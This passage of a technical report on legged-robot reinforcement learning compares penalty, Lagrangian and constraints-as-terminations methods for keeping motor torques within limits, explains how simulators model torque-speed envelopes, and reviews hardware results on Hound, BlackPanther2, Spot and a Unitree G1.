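| Body | No penalty | Fixed weight of 0.1 | Learned weight |
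|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%; 94.4 | 32.8%; 16.5 | 24.0%; 72.7 |
| Walker | 24.6%; 3,364 | 13.6%; 824 | 25.2%; 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%; 2,611 | 15.7%; 866 | 26.0%; 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%; 617 | 28.5%; 1,152 | 24.3%; 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%; 2,990 | 13.9%; −0.4 | 26.7%; 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%; 1,313 | 16.6%; 1,012 | 15.2%; 1,032 |

The same fixed weight suits the ant, leaves the humanoid over the limit and stops the half-cheetah from making any progress. Even a weight of 100 left the humanoid at 30.5%. The learned weight comes closer to the limit overall, but three of its six policies end slightly above 25%. The walker met the limit with no penalty, and earned more than five times as much reward that way as it did with the learned weight.

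The Lagrangian method still needs a step size η, but this seems easier to choose than a penalty weight. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 values spanning six orders of magnitude, first as fixed weights and then as step sizes. None of the fixed weights produced an average of 70%, while 15 of the 20 step sizes did. Of the fixed weights that met the requirement, the one closest to 70% gave 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for the Lagrangian method. They acknowledge that a finer search, with more training runs, might have found a good fixed weight.

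Lagrangian training can also fail to converge. On the sine example, the plain update never converges because the best x for any weight is still at one end. Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the update by making the weight respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated one. With enough damping, the method found the right answer at every level they tested.

The problem is worse for the two-gait robot, because its policy switches between always walking and always running as the learned weight drifts above and below 0.3. Its average over the whole of training may meet the limit, but the final policy uses only one gait. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep updating the weights after training, while the agent operates, and give them to the policy as an extra input. The weight then tracks how far the average has strayed from the limit, and the policy changes gait when the gap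 grows too large. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet their limits with probability one, but not that the limits hold at any single moment. The method works by letting the agent exceed the average limit for a while.

Delay also causes trouble, because the weight grows only after violations have occurred and stays high after they stop. To address this, Belouadah and colleagues add a correction that applies whenever the measured cost is over the limit. The correction is weaker where the cost responds steeply to changes in the policy, to avoid overshooting, and stronger where the response is flat. It vanishes once the policy is within the limit, so it doesn't change the solution of the constrained problem.

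They compared their method with eleven others on nine simulated tasks. The robots accumulate cost by moving too fast or entering unsafe regions, and the limit is an average of 25 per episode. Their method stayed under the limit on all nine tasks, with costs from 4.8 to 24.5. On a task in which a simulated car has to reach buttons, three well-known methods had costs of 33 to 35. Their method did not always earn the highest reward among those that stayed within the limit. On the half-cheetah, another method also stayed under 25 and scored 2,871, compared with 2,008 for theirs. None of these tasks limits torque. The cost limit also applies only to the average, so a policy that averages 24 satisfies it while still incurring cost in a typical episode.

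### Limits on legged robots

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained walking policies for six quadrupeds and the humanoid Atlas, with masses from 11 to 135 kg. They kept three reward terms, for following the commanded velocity, for squared torque and for smoothness, and turned everything else into 11 constraints. Some constraints limit an average, such as the average speed at which a foot slides along the ground, and others limit how often something undesirable happens. The torque constraint is of the second kind and limits the fraction of joint readings outside the permitted torque range to 0.025, using each joint's range from the robot's description file.

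With twelve joints and 100 control steps per second, a threshold of 0.025 allows 30 readings per second over the limit. Kim and colleagues would prefer zero but consider it hard to achieve with a policy that acts partly at random during training. Their algorithm also requires a threshold above zero. It adds log(d − C)/t to the reward for each constraint, where C is the measured cost, d the threshold and t a setting for steepness. As C approaches d, the logarithm falls toward minus infinity, which discourages the policy from crossing the threshold. A count of violations cannot be negative, so the logarithm would never be defined if d were zero.

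An untrained policy breaks most of the limits, which would leave the logarithm undefined, so Kim and colleagues relax each limit to slightly above the current violation rate and tighten it as the policy improves. In simulation, the trained policies exceeded their torque ranges on 0.0% to 0.4% of joint readings, well below the 2.5% allowed. Doubling the reward's torque or smoothness coefficient changed the behavior without breaking any constraint. With fixed penalties, changing one coefficient would have shifted the balance among all of them.

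They also checked about 25 minutes of outdoor data from the quadruped Raibo, whose joints were outside their torque ranges 0.2% of the time, or three seconds per joint.

The method also has settings to tune, such as the steepness of the logarithm. Making it ten times steeper near the limit, so that it took effect only very close to the limit, left the measure of the body's bouncing, rolling and pitching at 0.45, above its limit of 0.35. Torque violations stayed at 0.2%.

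### Constraints as terminations

*CaT*, short for "constraints as terminations" (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024), uses a simpler mechanism that adds a few lines of code to ordinary reinforcement learning. The robot, Solo-12, is a light quadruped whose motors should not apply more than 3 Nm.

At each control step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the excess for every constraint. A joint at 3.6 Nm has an excess of 0.6.
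2. It divides each excess by the largest one seen recently for that constraint. If that was 1.2 Nm, the result is 0.5.
3. It multiplies the result by a maximum probability, p. With p at 0.25, this gives 0.125.
4. It takes the highest value over all constraints, called δ, and treats it as the probability that the episode ends there.
5. It multiplies the reward for this step and for all later steps by 1 − δ.

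The simulated robot keeps walking after a violation, and only its rewards shrink. In this example, each violation removes 12.5% of the reward the policy could still earn, so ten such steps in a row, a fifth of a second, leave 26%. Because the penalty is a fraction of that remaining reward, nobody has to tune a weight to the reward's scale. The penalty also doesn't fade as the policy improves. Once the largest recent excess has fallen to 0.1 Nm, an excess of 0.05 Nm still removes 12.5%.

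A violation that cuts future reward by 12.5% still benefits the policy if it would otherwise raise that reward by more than 14%, say by saving the robot from a fall. To limit this, Chane-Sane and colleagues raise p from 0.05 to 0.25 over the course of training for most constraints, including torque, and call these constraints soft. They keep p at 1 throughout training for collisions of the body or knees and for hard foot impacts.

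They compared four methods on flat ground in simulation, with four training runs each:

| Method | Task reward | Time with any joint over 3 Nm |
|---|---|---|
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |
| N-P3O | 593.2 | 8% |
| Every constraint hard (p = 1) | 0 | not applicable |
| Any violation ends all future reward | 0 | not applicable |

A ten-second episode has 500 steps, so a violation rate of 0.5% means two or three steps with a violation, and 8% means 40. N-P3O is the team's own reproduction of the kinked-penalty method, and it converged only after the team turned two of the constraints back into rewards. Its original developers might have got better results, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

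The two zeros are more informative. There are more than 60 constraints, and at the start of training the robot is always breaking at least one. If every violation removes all future reward, falling over and nearly walking both earn nothing, so the policy gets no signal about which is better. Learning depended on letting the policy break the torque limit at first and penalizing it in proportion to the violation.

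On the real robot, CaT policies crossed stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body in 79% of attempts, and at least one joint exceeded the 3 Nm torque limit 0.5% of the time. A second version, which also expressed the walking task as a constraint, succeeded in 91% of attempts but exceeded the limit 1.7% of the time, so there was still a trade-off between performing the task and respecting the limit.

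The same laboratory later used CaT for a harder course. In *SoloParkour*, Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024) trained Solo-12 to leap, crawl and climb using a depth camera, and the robot cleared obstacles 1.5 times its own height. Their reward measures only progress in the commanded direction. They write that maximizing this reward alone leads to behavior that exceeds the real robot's capabilities and cannot transfer to it. They think that using constraints instead of the usual penalties was crucial to the transfer.

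### Violation rates come from the states that training sampled

The rates for Solo-12 and Raibo are not directly comparable, because the Solo-12 rate counts any moment when at least one of twelve joints is over its limit, while the Raibo rate is an average over the joints. For the same behavior, the Solo-12 method can give a rate up to twelve times as high.

Both robots also exceeded their limits in reality, so those limits were below what the motors could physically do. A motor with a 3 Nm limit reached 3.2 Nm, for example, so that limit protects the hardware. A 0.5% violation rate may be acceptable for a limit of this kind. If the limit is instead the most torque a motor can produce, the real leg will move differently from the simulated one whenever the simulation exceeds it.

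Those moments tend to come when the robot most needs the torque. In the CaT tests on the real robot, the rate was 0.08% going straight up stairs and 1.1% on the platform, the hardest climb. An average over easy and hard ground understates the rate on hard ground, where a shortfall would matter.

A policy that never exceeds the limit in testing may still exceed it in use. After 1,000 independent test episodes without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 episodes, at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to conditions like those in the test, and a shove from an unusual angle or a patch of ice may put the robot in a state that no test episode contained.

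Constrained training reduces how often the policy commands too much torque in the states it was trained on, but it doesn't change the simulated physics. The simulator still computes how a joint moves at 3.6 Nm, or at 36 Nm, and the network can still output a command that requires that much torque.

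## How is an actuator limit built into a simulator?

A programmer keeps a simulated joint within its motor's limits by clipping the controller's computed torque before the physics engine uses it to compute the motion.

### One control step

Suppose a motor drives a knee through a 10:1 gearbox, so it turns ten times as fast as the knee. The motor can produce 12 Nm at low speed, but only 4 Nm at 400 radians per second (rad/s). The knee is turning at 40 rad/s, so the motor is turning at 400. Under the procedure that Shin and colleagues used for Hound, one step goes like this:

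1. The policy outputs a target angle, here 0.8 radians ahead of the knee's present angle.
2. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller, the damped spring described earlier, turns the gap into a torque. It multiplies the gap by a stiffness and subtracts a damping coefficient times the joint's speed. With a stiffness of 200 Nm per radian and a damping of 1, the result is 200 × 0.8 − 1 × 40 = 120 Nm.
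3. The program converts this to motor coordinates. The motor would have to produce 120/10 = 12 Nm at 400 rad/s.
4. It looks up the motor's limit at that speed and clips 12 Nm to 4.
5. It converts back to joint coordinates, which gives 40 Nm at the knee.
6. The physics engine applies 40 Nm, computes the accelerations and integrates them, which moves the robot forward by one small time step.

Steps 2 to 6 usually run more often than step 1. In Miller and colleagues' Spot simulator, the policy runs 50 times a second and the PD controller runs 200 times. Each target angle therefore produces four torques, and the program has to clip each torque separately because the joint's speed keeps changing.

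Step 3 is more complicated on Hound, because its hip and knee actuators form a single unit and part of the knee's gearbox turns with the hip. The knee motor's speed is the knee's speed times its gear ratio, plus the hip's speed. If the ratio were 10, a knee at 20 rad/s and a hip at 10 rad/s would put the knee motor at 210 rad/s instead of 200. A limit written for the knee joint alone cannot account for the hip's contribution.

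### From a rectangle to a slope

The standard file format for describing robots, URDF, stores one maximum torque and one maximum speed for each joint. On a graph of torque against speed, these limits form a rectangle, with full torque available right up to top speed. A real motor has less torque at high speed because it runs out of voltage. Shin and colleagues write the voltage limit as

−V ≤ (R/K_t)τ + ω/K_v ≤ V.

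Here V is the supply voltage, R the resistance of the coils, τ the motor's torque and ω its speed. K_t is the torque per ampere, so τ/K_t is the current and (R/K_t)τ is the voltage needed to push that current through the coils. K_v is the speed per volt, so ω/K_v is the back-EMF. The sum of these two voltages must stay between −V and V. The formula leaves out the extra voltage needed while the current is changing.

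The motor in the example has V = 48 V, R = 0.2 Ω, K_t = 0.1 Nm per ampere and K_v = 10 rad/s per volt. Each newton-meter takes 0.2/0.1 = 2 V. At 400 rad/s the back-EMF is 40 V, which leaves 8 V, enough for 4 Nm. The rectangle allows 12 Nm at that speed, which would take 24 + 40 = 64 V.

At a standstill, the voltage limit alone would allow 24 Nm, but that takes 240 amperes. Shin and colleagues therefore also cap the torque at the motor's peak, here 12 Nm. The cap is the tighter limit up to 240 rad/s. Above that speed, the available torque falls linearly to zero at 480 rad/s.

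Friction reduces the torque further. According to Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo DC Motor Model*, the physics simulator MuJoCo subtracts friction after clipping because the current limit applies to the torque that the coils produce, not the torque that reaches the shaft.

### Braking

When the motor slows the joint, torque and speed have opposite signs. At 400 rad/s the voltage limit becomes −48 ≤ 2τ + 40, which allows braking torques up to 44 Nm. The 12 Nm cap is tighter, so the motor can brake with its full 12 Nm at this speed, although it can drive with only 4 Nm.

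Some simulators leave out this difference. The motor model in *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* applies the same limit in both directions, so it would allow the example motor only 4 Nm of braking torque at 400 rad/s. This is cautious, but it means the simulated robot can't brake as hard as the real one.

An outside force, such as a hard landing, can spin the motor faster than 480 rad/s. At 500 rad/s the back-EMF is 50 V, and the voltage limit allows only torques of −1 Nm or below, so the motor brakes whatever torque the controller commands.

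### Voltage and magnetism near top speed

The voltage limit above treats the motor as a direct-current machine. Most modern legged robots use permanent magnet synchronous motors, as Bjelonic and colleagues note. These run on alternating current in three sets of coils. Engineers describe them along two axes that rotate with the rotor: the d-axis, which lines up with the rotor's magnets, and the q-axis, a quarter of a magnetic cycle away. Only the q-axis current i produces torque in the BlackPanther2 model of Tao and colleagues, because the drive electronics hold the d-axis current at zero. The voltages are

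v_q = Ri + Nωψ and v_d = −NωLi,

and the torque is (3/2)Nψi. N is the number of pairs of magnetic poles on the rotor, ψ is the flux from the magnets through the coils, and L is the inductance of the coils, which measures how much voltage a changing current induces in them. The term Nωψ is the back-EMF.

Simpler models set v_d to zero because there is no d-axis current. But the q-axis current induces a voltage on the d-axis as the motor turns, and this voltage grows with both speed and torque. The two axes are perpendicular, so their voltages combine like the sides of a right triangle:

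v_d² + v_q² ≤ (γV/√3)².

Dividing the battery's voltage by √3 gives the highest voltage the electronics can apply to one set of coils, and γ is a safety margin of 0.95. For BlackPanther2's 60 V supply, the right-hand side is (32.9 V)².

The same idea can be applied to the example motor. Take 48 V as the total available and 2τ + ω/10 as the q-axis voltage, and suppose that at 400 rad/s each ampere induces 0.4 V on the d-axis. The available driving torque, in Nm, is then:

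| Motor speed (rad/s) | Rectangle | Voltage limit with 12 Nm cap | With d-axis voltage as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 240 | 12 | 12 | 9.3 |
| 300 | 12 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 400 | 12 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 480 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The correction makes no difference at a standstill, where the speed is zero, or at top speed, where the current is zero. It is largest near 240 rad/s, where the motor is both turning fast and heavily loaded.

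Tao and colleagues also model magnetic saturation, the shortfall in torque at high current. If the controller commands a torque τ_c and the motor's maximum is τ_m, the simulated motor delivers

τ_c(1 − α|τ_c|/τ_m),

where they fit α to measurements of torque and current. If α were 0.2, a command for the maximum torque would produce 80% of it, and a command for half the maximum would produce 90% of what was commanded. Shin and colleagues deal with the same shortfall on the robot instead. They measured how Hound's torque depends on current, and the robot's software raises the current so that the motor delivers the torque the policy expects. Either method makes the simulated and real torques agree, but only raising the current restores the lost torque, and it heats the coils more.

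### Delay, rate and joint angle

The envelope limits how much torque a motor can produce but doesn't model delay. To model late commands, a simulator can hold each one in a buffer for a few time steps. *Actuators*, from the documentation of mjlab, a robot-learning framework built on MuJoCo, describes a delay that applies only to the policy's target, while the PD controller still uses the joint's current position and speed. This matches a real robot, where the PD loop runs on board thousands of times a second but the policy's target arrives late. The delay must be a whole number of physics steps. At 500 steps a second, a two-step delay is 4 milliseconds.

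Torque also takes time to build up, because inductance slows changes in current. The time constant is L/R, which is half a millisecond for the example motor if its inductance is 0.1 millihenries. A simulation with 5-millisecond steps can ignore this delay. Some drive electronics also cap how quickly the current may change. If the cap were 10,000 amperes per second, the example motor's torque could rise by at most 1,000 Nm per second, so it would take 12 milliseconds to reach 12 Nm. Google DeepMind's motor model can include such a cap, but it only takes effect if the user also turns on the simulation of inductance. The model can separately limit how fast the target angle moves.

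Some limits depend on the angle of the joint. Spot's motors turn its knees through a screw mechanism, and the torque available at the knee varies as the leg bends. Miller and colleagues cap the knee torque at the lower of two curves, one giving maximum torque against angle and the other against speed. The speed curve stays at 97 Nm up to about 9.5 rad/s and falls to zero at about 25 rad/s, so at 17 rad/s it allows roughly half the maximum. In the other direction, the maximum is about 109 Nm. The hips have constant torque limits.

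A designer can also clip to a limit stricter than the motor's. The low-gravity jumping robot has leg motors rated at up to 24.8 Nm, but its simulator caps them at 10 Nm for walking and 12 Nm for turning in mid-air. During mid-air turns, the simulator also allows only braking torques once a joint exceeds a chosen speed. This rule applies only in simulation, so the real motors could keep accelerating a joint past that speed unless the policy has learned to stay below it.

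### Where the numbers come from

The basic envelope in Google DeepMind's model requires only the motor constant, the resistance and the maximum torque. The simplest source for these values is the motor's data sheet. In standard units, the torque per ampere equals the back-EMF per unit of speed, which is why the example pairs K_t = 0.1 with its reciprocal, K_v = 10. If the data sheet lists a top speed of 480 rad/s at 48 V, K_t is 48/480 = 0.1. If it also lists a standstill torque of 24 Nm, the resistance is 0.1 × 48/24 = 0.2 Ω.

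The maximum torque is harder to read off a data sheet, because motors have two current ratings, and the peak rating is typically 5 to 10 times the continuous one. The *isaaclab.actuators* documentation for Isaac Lab, Nvidia's robot-learning framework, calls the torque cap the "continuous torque" but defines it as the most the motor can produce for a short period. An engineer who relies on the name might enter a limit several times lower than the definition implies.

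Gearboxes also lose some torque. NVIDIA's guide to using data sheets gives the maximum joint torque as the controller's maximum current times the torque per ampere, the gear ratio and the gearbox's efficiency. With 120 amperes, a 10:1 ratio and 80% efficiency, the example joint's maximum is 96 Nm, compared with 120 Nm without gearbox losses.

Bench tests replace the manufacturer's figures with measurements. Chen and colleagues measured the torque-speed curves of Booster T1's actuators, but entered only one point from each curve into the simulator, the knee point, where torque starts to fall. For the robot's knee joint, this gave limits of 60 Nm and 12.57 rad/s. These limits again form a rectangle, but a more conservative one than the table's. For the example motor, it would end at 240 rad/s instead of 480. The motor can produce every combination of torque and speed inside the rectangle, but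 it can also reach higher speeds at lower torque, which the model leaves out. According to Isaac Lab's documentation, when a joint exceeds the physics engine's speed limit, the engine tries to brake it, whereas a real motor at that speed could still be driving the joint.

Engineers can also fit actuator parameters to recordings from the robot, which helps when they can't remove the motors for testing. Miller and colleagues fitted two parameters for joint friction and six for the shape of the knee's torque-speed envelope. They first trained a policy in a simulator with default values and ran it on Spot five times for each of four command sequences. Then they gave simulated robots the same commands and compared the distributions of joint angles, joint speeds and policy outputs with those in the recordings. This avoids comparing motions moment by moment, which works poorly because small errors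 add up until the simulated and real robots are doing different things. A search algorithm called CMA-ES tried ten sets of values per round for 100 rounds, concentrating each new round around the sets that had matched best. The team then trained a new policy with the fitted values.

Recordings used to fit an actuator limit have to include motion that the limit affects. Bjelonic and colleagues hung each robot off the ground, swung its legs at rising frequencies, and fitted four properties of every joint: its inertia, damping, friction and angle sensor offset. They also fitted one delay for the whole robot, which makes 49 numbers for a robot with twelve joints. Their equation for a joint includes a torque limit, but they did not fit it. Legs that swing freely in the air probably never come close to that limit. Spot's recordings included running at 4 m/s, which loads the motors much more heavily.

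Another source is an actuator network, a neural network that learns how the motor responds. Earlier versions learned to predict torque, so they needed sensors that measure it. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, Fey, Margolis and colleagues trained one from joint-angle measurements alone, for a robot arm on the back of a 60 kg quadruped. They sent torque commands to the arm's motors in square waves, sine waves and random patterns, and recorded how the joints moved. In simulation, the network takes in the last 100 milliseconds of position and speed errors at a joint and outputs a correction, which the simulator adds to the commanded torque. They trained the network with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the simulated joint ended up where the real one did.

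A network can reproduce friction and lag that are hard to write as equations. But it learns a typical response rather than a limit, so it can predict an impossible torque in a situation unlike its training data. mjlab's version prevents this by clipping the network's output to a torque-speed envelope. Tao and colleagues also object that networks combine several physical effects, which makes the motor's limits hard to identify.

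### What simulators offer, and what their defaults leave out

Isaac Lab, mjlab and MuJoCo can all model a sloping torque-speed envelope, but the user has to choose it.

mjlab's documentation describes a position controller with a flat torque limit as "the most common starting point". One of its examples covers the Unitree G1 humanoid. The code stores a motor's torque limit of 88 Nm and speed limit of 32 rad/s, but then passes only the torque limit to the simulated joint. The simulated motor can therefore produce 88 Nm at any speed. mjlab also has three actuator types that include the slope, and any type can have a delay.

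Isaac Lab's simplest actuator type leaves the PD control to the physics engine and has a constant torque limit. If the user doesn't set the limit, Isaac Lab takes it from the robot's description file, so an error there carries over into training. Isaac Lab ignores velocity_limit for this actuator type, so a user who wants a speed limit has to set velocity_limit_sim instead. Other types add the torque-speed slope, delay, limits that depend on joint angle, or a learned network.

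MuJoCo's motor model is the most detailed of the three. It can simulate inductance, friction and coil temperature. But when it runs as a position controller, the supply voltage has no limit unless the user sets one. Without a limit, the controller can apply enough voltage to overcome the back-EMF at any speed, so the torque no longer falls with speed. Simulated heating raises the coils' resistance and so lowers the torque at a given voltage, but the motor doesn't cut its current or shut down when it gets too hot. The model also omits magnetic saturation.

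According to NVIDIA's *Newton Actuators*, the Isaac Sim simulator can pass each command through an optional delay, a controller and then a series of clipping stages, so a user can combine a torque-speed slope with a limit that depends on joint angle. NVIDIA's *Isaac Sim Core (Actuators)* explains that joints without one of these actuators keep the plain spring-and-damper settings from the robot's file. The built-in clipping stages work on one joint at a time, so a limit like Spot's, where all twelve motors share a power budget, would need custom code.

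Detailed actuator models can also make a simulation less stable. When mjlab computes torque in its own code, the physics engine can't account for how that torque will change as the joint speeds up during a time step. Errors can then grow if the controller is stiff or the time step is long. A flat limit inside the physics engine avoids this problem, which may be partly why it is the usual starting point. MuJoCo's motor model also runs inside the engine, so it includes the slope without this drawback.

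### What clipping does to the penalties

As in Hound's training, the squared-torque penalty in Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* uses the torque after clipping. In the worked example, the PD controller computed 120 Nm and the knee received 40 Nm, so the penalty is based on 40² = 1,600, not 120² = 14,400.

If the policy had put its target 1.6 radians ahead instead of 0.8, the controller would have computed 280 Nm and the knee would still have received 40 Nm. The motion and the torque penalty would have been the same during that time step. At this joint speed, any target more than 0.4 radians ahead produces 40 Nm. A policy that often sets targets far beyond that point loses fine control, because small corrections to the target no longer change the torque.

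The action-rate penalty still applies, because it is calculated from the policy's raw output. With Booster T1's settings, where the controller multiplies the output by 0.25 and the penalty weight is 0.1, moving the target from 0.8 to 1.6 radians ahead between two policy steps adds a penalty of about 1.0 if the joint's own movement is ignored. This is a ninth of the reward for perfect tracking in one step. Holding the target there adds no further action-rate penalty. Isaac Lab also has a penalty on the squared size of the output, which continues for as long as the target stays extreme, but this penalty also applies to large outputs that the motor could follow without reaching its limit.

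A more direct option in Isaac Lab penalizes the difference between the torque before and after clipping. This difference would be 80 Nm for the first target, 240 Nm for the second, and zero for any command within the motor's limits. The penalty works only when Isaac Lab computes the torque itself, because the physics engine does not output the torque it applies. Since clipping already keeps the simulated knee within its limit, the penalty's weight affects only how far the policy's commands exceed that limit.

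## What happened when robots were trained with the limits in the simulator?

Shin and colleagues tested how much clipping helps a real robot by training two policies for Hound with the same rewards, clipping the torques for only one of them, and running both on the hardware. Tao and colleagues made a similar comparison for BlackPanther2, but only in simulation. Miller and colleagues also made one for Spot, but they changed several things about the simulator at once.

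### Hound with and without clipping

Shin and colleagues released their study as a preprint in 2023 and published a version in IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine in 2025. They wanted Hound to run as fast as possible, so besides clipping, they rewarded a symmetrical gait, which spreads the load over all four legs, and fitted a lighter foot, which cut the mass of the lower leg to 38% of the original. They trained one policy with all three changes and three others that each left out one change. They kept the penalties on torque, joint speed, joint acceleration and abrupt commands in the reward throughout.

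They then raised the speed of a treadmill in steps of 0.5 m/s. A policy passed a step if the robot kept up for 10 seconds.

| Policy | Highest speed passed |
|---|---|
| All three changes | 6.5 m/s |
| Without the gait reward | 6.0 m/s |
| With the original foot | 5.5 m/s |
| Without clipping in training | 4.5 m/s |

Leaving out the clipping reduced the real robot's top speed by 2 m/s, more than either of the other omissions. The robot fell at 5 m/s with the policy trained without clipping, although the policies trained with and without it could both run at 6.5 m/s in simulation.

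Shin and colleagues took the policy trained without clipping and ran it in a simulator with clipping turned on. The policy was the same in both cases, so any loss of reward came from the torque that clipping removed. Below 3 m/s the reward did not drop, because the policy's torques were already within the motors' torque-speed envelope. From 4 m/s upward it dropped, and the drop grew with speed.

In treadmill tests, Shin and colleagues subtracted each policy's reward on the real robot from its reward in simulation. The difference stopped growing at about 3.5 m/s with clipping in training, but kept growing until the robot fell without it. At 6.5 m/s, the torques and speeds of the real motors were close to the simulated ones. Early in each stance, when the knee motor was braking, its torque and speed followed the sloping edge of the torque-speed envelope, so the policy was using all the available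 torque.

The policy trained with clipping also worked outdoors. Hound reached 5.9 m/s on an athletics track and completed all nine of its 100-meter runs without falling.

### Impossible commands during training

Shin and colleagues also counted how often the policies commanded torques that the motors could not produce. In each round of training, 400 simulated robots ran for 4 seconds at 100 control steps per second, for a total of 160,000 steps. They repeated the training with four random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices.

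Training began with target forward speeds of at most 1.5 m/s, and almost none of the commands were infeasible. As the range widened toward 7 m/s, the share of infeasible commands rose both with and without clipping, but it settled at a lower level with clipping.

Clipping removes the benefit of commanding torque beyond the actuator's limit, but the smoothness penalty still applies. Without clipping, the extra torque makes the simulated robot faster, and the reward for that speed can exceed the penalty.

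### How far to trust the Hound result

The treadmill figures appear to come from one trained policy per condition, and Shin and colleagues do not report how many attempts each policy had at each speed. A single policy may not be representative, because policies trained in the same way can behave differently on hardware. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes three policies trained for a humanoid with a standard method, changing only the random seed. On the real robot, two walked and one failed.

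Chance is unlikely to explain all of Hound's 2 m/s difference, because the difference spans four steps of the treadmill test and losses occurred at similar speeds in the simulated test. But another pair of policies might have differed by 1 m/s or 3 m/s.

It is also unclear what limits remained when Shin and colleagues turned off the clipping. Hound's description file contains a fixed maximum torque and speed for each joint. If the simulator still enforced those, the experiment compared a rectangular torque-speed limit with a sloping one, and training with no limits at all might have given worse results.

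### A rectangle, a slope and a refined model

Tao and colleagues compared a rectangular limit with two sloping ones, one from the usual direct-current motor model and one from their refined model. Every policy had the same reward terms, range of commanded speeds and amount of training.

They also varied how training chose the commanded speed. It either picked any speed in the range, which went up to 12 m/s, or picked one within 1 m/s of the robot's current speed. They trained the policies in one simulator, Isaac Gym, and measured their top speeds in another, MuJoCo:

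| Torque limit in training | Any speed in the range | Speeds near the current one |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 9.4 m/s | 11.0 m/s |
| Usual motor model | not tested | 11.7 m/s |
| Refined model | 11.0 m/s | 12.4 m/s |

Tao and colleagues report that their full method was 31.9% faster than the baseline, reaching 12.4 m/s instead of 9.4 m/s. Only about half of that gain comes from the motor model. Replacing the rectangle with the refined model added 1.6 m/s with the first way of choosing commands and 1.4 m/s with the second. Changing how training chose commands added 1.6 m/s with the rectangle and 1.4 m/s with the refined model. In the right-hand column, the usual slope added 0.7 m/s and the refinement added another 0.7 m/s.

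The rectangle also made the robot less steady. With commands near the current speed, the policy trained on the rectangle scored 21% worse than the full method on a measure of how much the body pitched and rolled. Tao and colleagues attribute this to "unrealizable envelopes that the policy exploits during training". When the motors then deliver less than they did in training, the robot lacks power and its body pitches back and forth.

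A rectangular limit caps both torque and speed, so a policy can exploit it in the corner where both are high. The baseline policy and the refined-model policy both ran the motors at the edge of the limits in their own training simulators. The refined model moved that edge to the real motors' limits.

The comparison may be biased. Tao and colleagues say the MuJoCo test had "realistic dynamic constraints". If those constraints came from the refined model, the test favored the policy trained on that model.

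On the real BlackPanther2, they report results only for the full method. The robot reached 13.2 m/s on a treadmill, with side tethers to limit drift and an overhead tether in case of a fall. None of these was engaged at peak speed. On concrete outdoors, it reached 11.65 m/s and ran 100 meters in 11.67 seconds. Its motor torques and speeds there closely matched the simulation. These runs show that a policy trained on the refined model can transfer to the robot, but not how much slower the policy trained on the rectangle would have been.

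Tao and colleagues also compare simulated and outdoor top speeds across projects. BlackPanther2 reached 94% of its simulated top speed outdoors and Hound reached 91%, while two other learned controllers, RLvRL and HACL, reached 68% and 61%. This comparison is weaker evidence because the projects used different robots, surfaces and training methods.

### Fitted limits on Spot

On an outdoor running track, Spot's baseline policy sustained about 3.7 m/s, and the policy that Miller and colleagues trained after fitting the simulator sustained 5.2 m/s. The robot's default controller reaches 1.6 m/s. The new policy could also run with all four feet briefly off the ground, which earlier policies had failed to do on the real robot.

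The results don't show how much of the gain came from the torque-speed limits. The search fitted the friction and the limits together, and Miller and colleagues did not train a policy with only one of the two. If the fitted values are accurate, the knee friction was 0.18 Nm and the torque limit was 97 Nm, which suggests that the limits mattered more. But the team also made small changes to the reward weights before retraining. They also credit their model of sensor noise, and it is unclear whether the baseline policy had trained with it.

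The fit may have loosened the knee's limit. The search started from a maximum of 70 Nm that fell linearly to zero at 20 rad/s, which allows 35 Nm at 10 rad/s. The fitted curve allows about 94 Nm at that speed. If the baseline policy trained with the starting values, its simulated knee was much weaker than the real one, and the new policy gained speed partly by using torque the real knee could always produce. But Miller and colleagues saw less torque than they expected in their first tests on the robot, which suggests that the original simulator allowed too much. Either way, the study supports fitting the limit accurately, which doesn't necessarily mean making it stricter.

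### How strong were the penalties?

In all three studies, the policies trained with poorer models of the actuator limits still had penalties in their rewards. The studies therefore measure what a better model adds to those penalties. They do not compare a well-modeled limit with penalties tuned as carefully as possible to do the same job.

BlackPanther2's power penalty failed to keep the policy inside the envelope, which is unsurprising because the penalty was very weak. With a weight of 10⁻⁶ per watt, it would be only 0.024 per step even if all twelve joints each used 2 kilowatts at once. That is 1.6% of the reward for perfect tracking.

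Hound is a better test because its torque penalty was much heavier. With the published weights, one joint at 100 Nm incurs a penalty of 2.0 per step, more than a fifth of the maximum tracking reward of 9.0. Even so, the policy trained without clipping used torques outside the envelope at high speed. But Shin and colleagues raised the tracking weights during training, which reduced the torque penalty's relative weight.

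Shin and colleagues did not look for a torque weight that would keep this policy within the envelope. Such a weight might exist, but it would probably make Hound slower, since the robot already tended to stop following fast commands as the penalties grew. They suggest comparing their method with constrained training in future work.

### A penalty on top of the limits

*OmniXtreme* includes a hardware test that adds a penalty after the torque-speed limits are already in place. The robot is a Unitree G1 humanoid, and the task is to copy acrobatic motions. A first policy learns the motions by imitating specialist policies. A second, smaller network then learns to correct its output in a more realistic simulator. *OmniXtreme* reports how the robot performed as the team added features to this second stage:

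| Second stage of training | Flips | Breakdancing | Acrobatics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | unstable | unstable | failed |
| Torque-speed limits | stable | unstable | unstable |
| Limits and wider randomization | stable | stable | failed, mainly through power protection |
| Limits, randomization and a braking-power penalty | stable | stable | stable |

Randomization means varying the simulated terrain, starting pose and other conditions so that the policy learns to handle unexpected conditions. The limits were enough to steady the flips, but acrobatic landings were still a problem because the knee motors brake hard and absorb a lot of power, which can trigger the robot's overcurrent protection. A torque-speed envelope does not include that protection, so the penalty compensated by discouraging hard braking.

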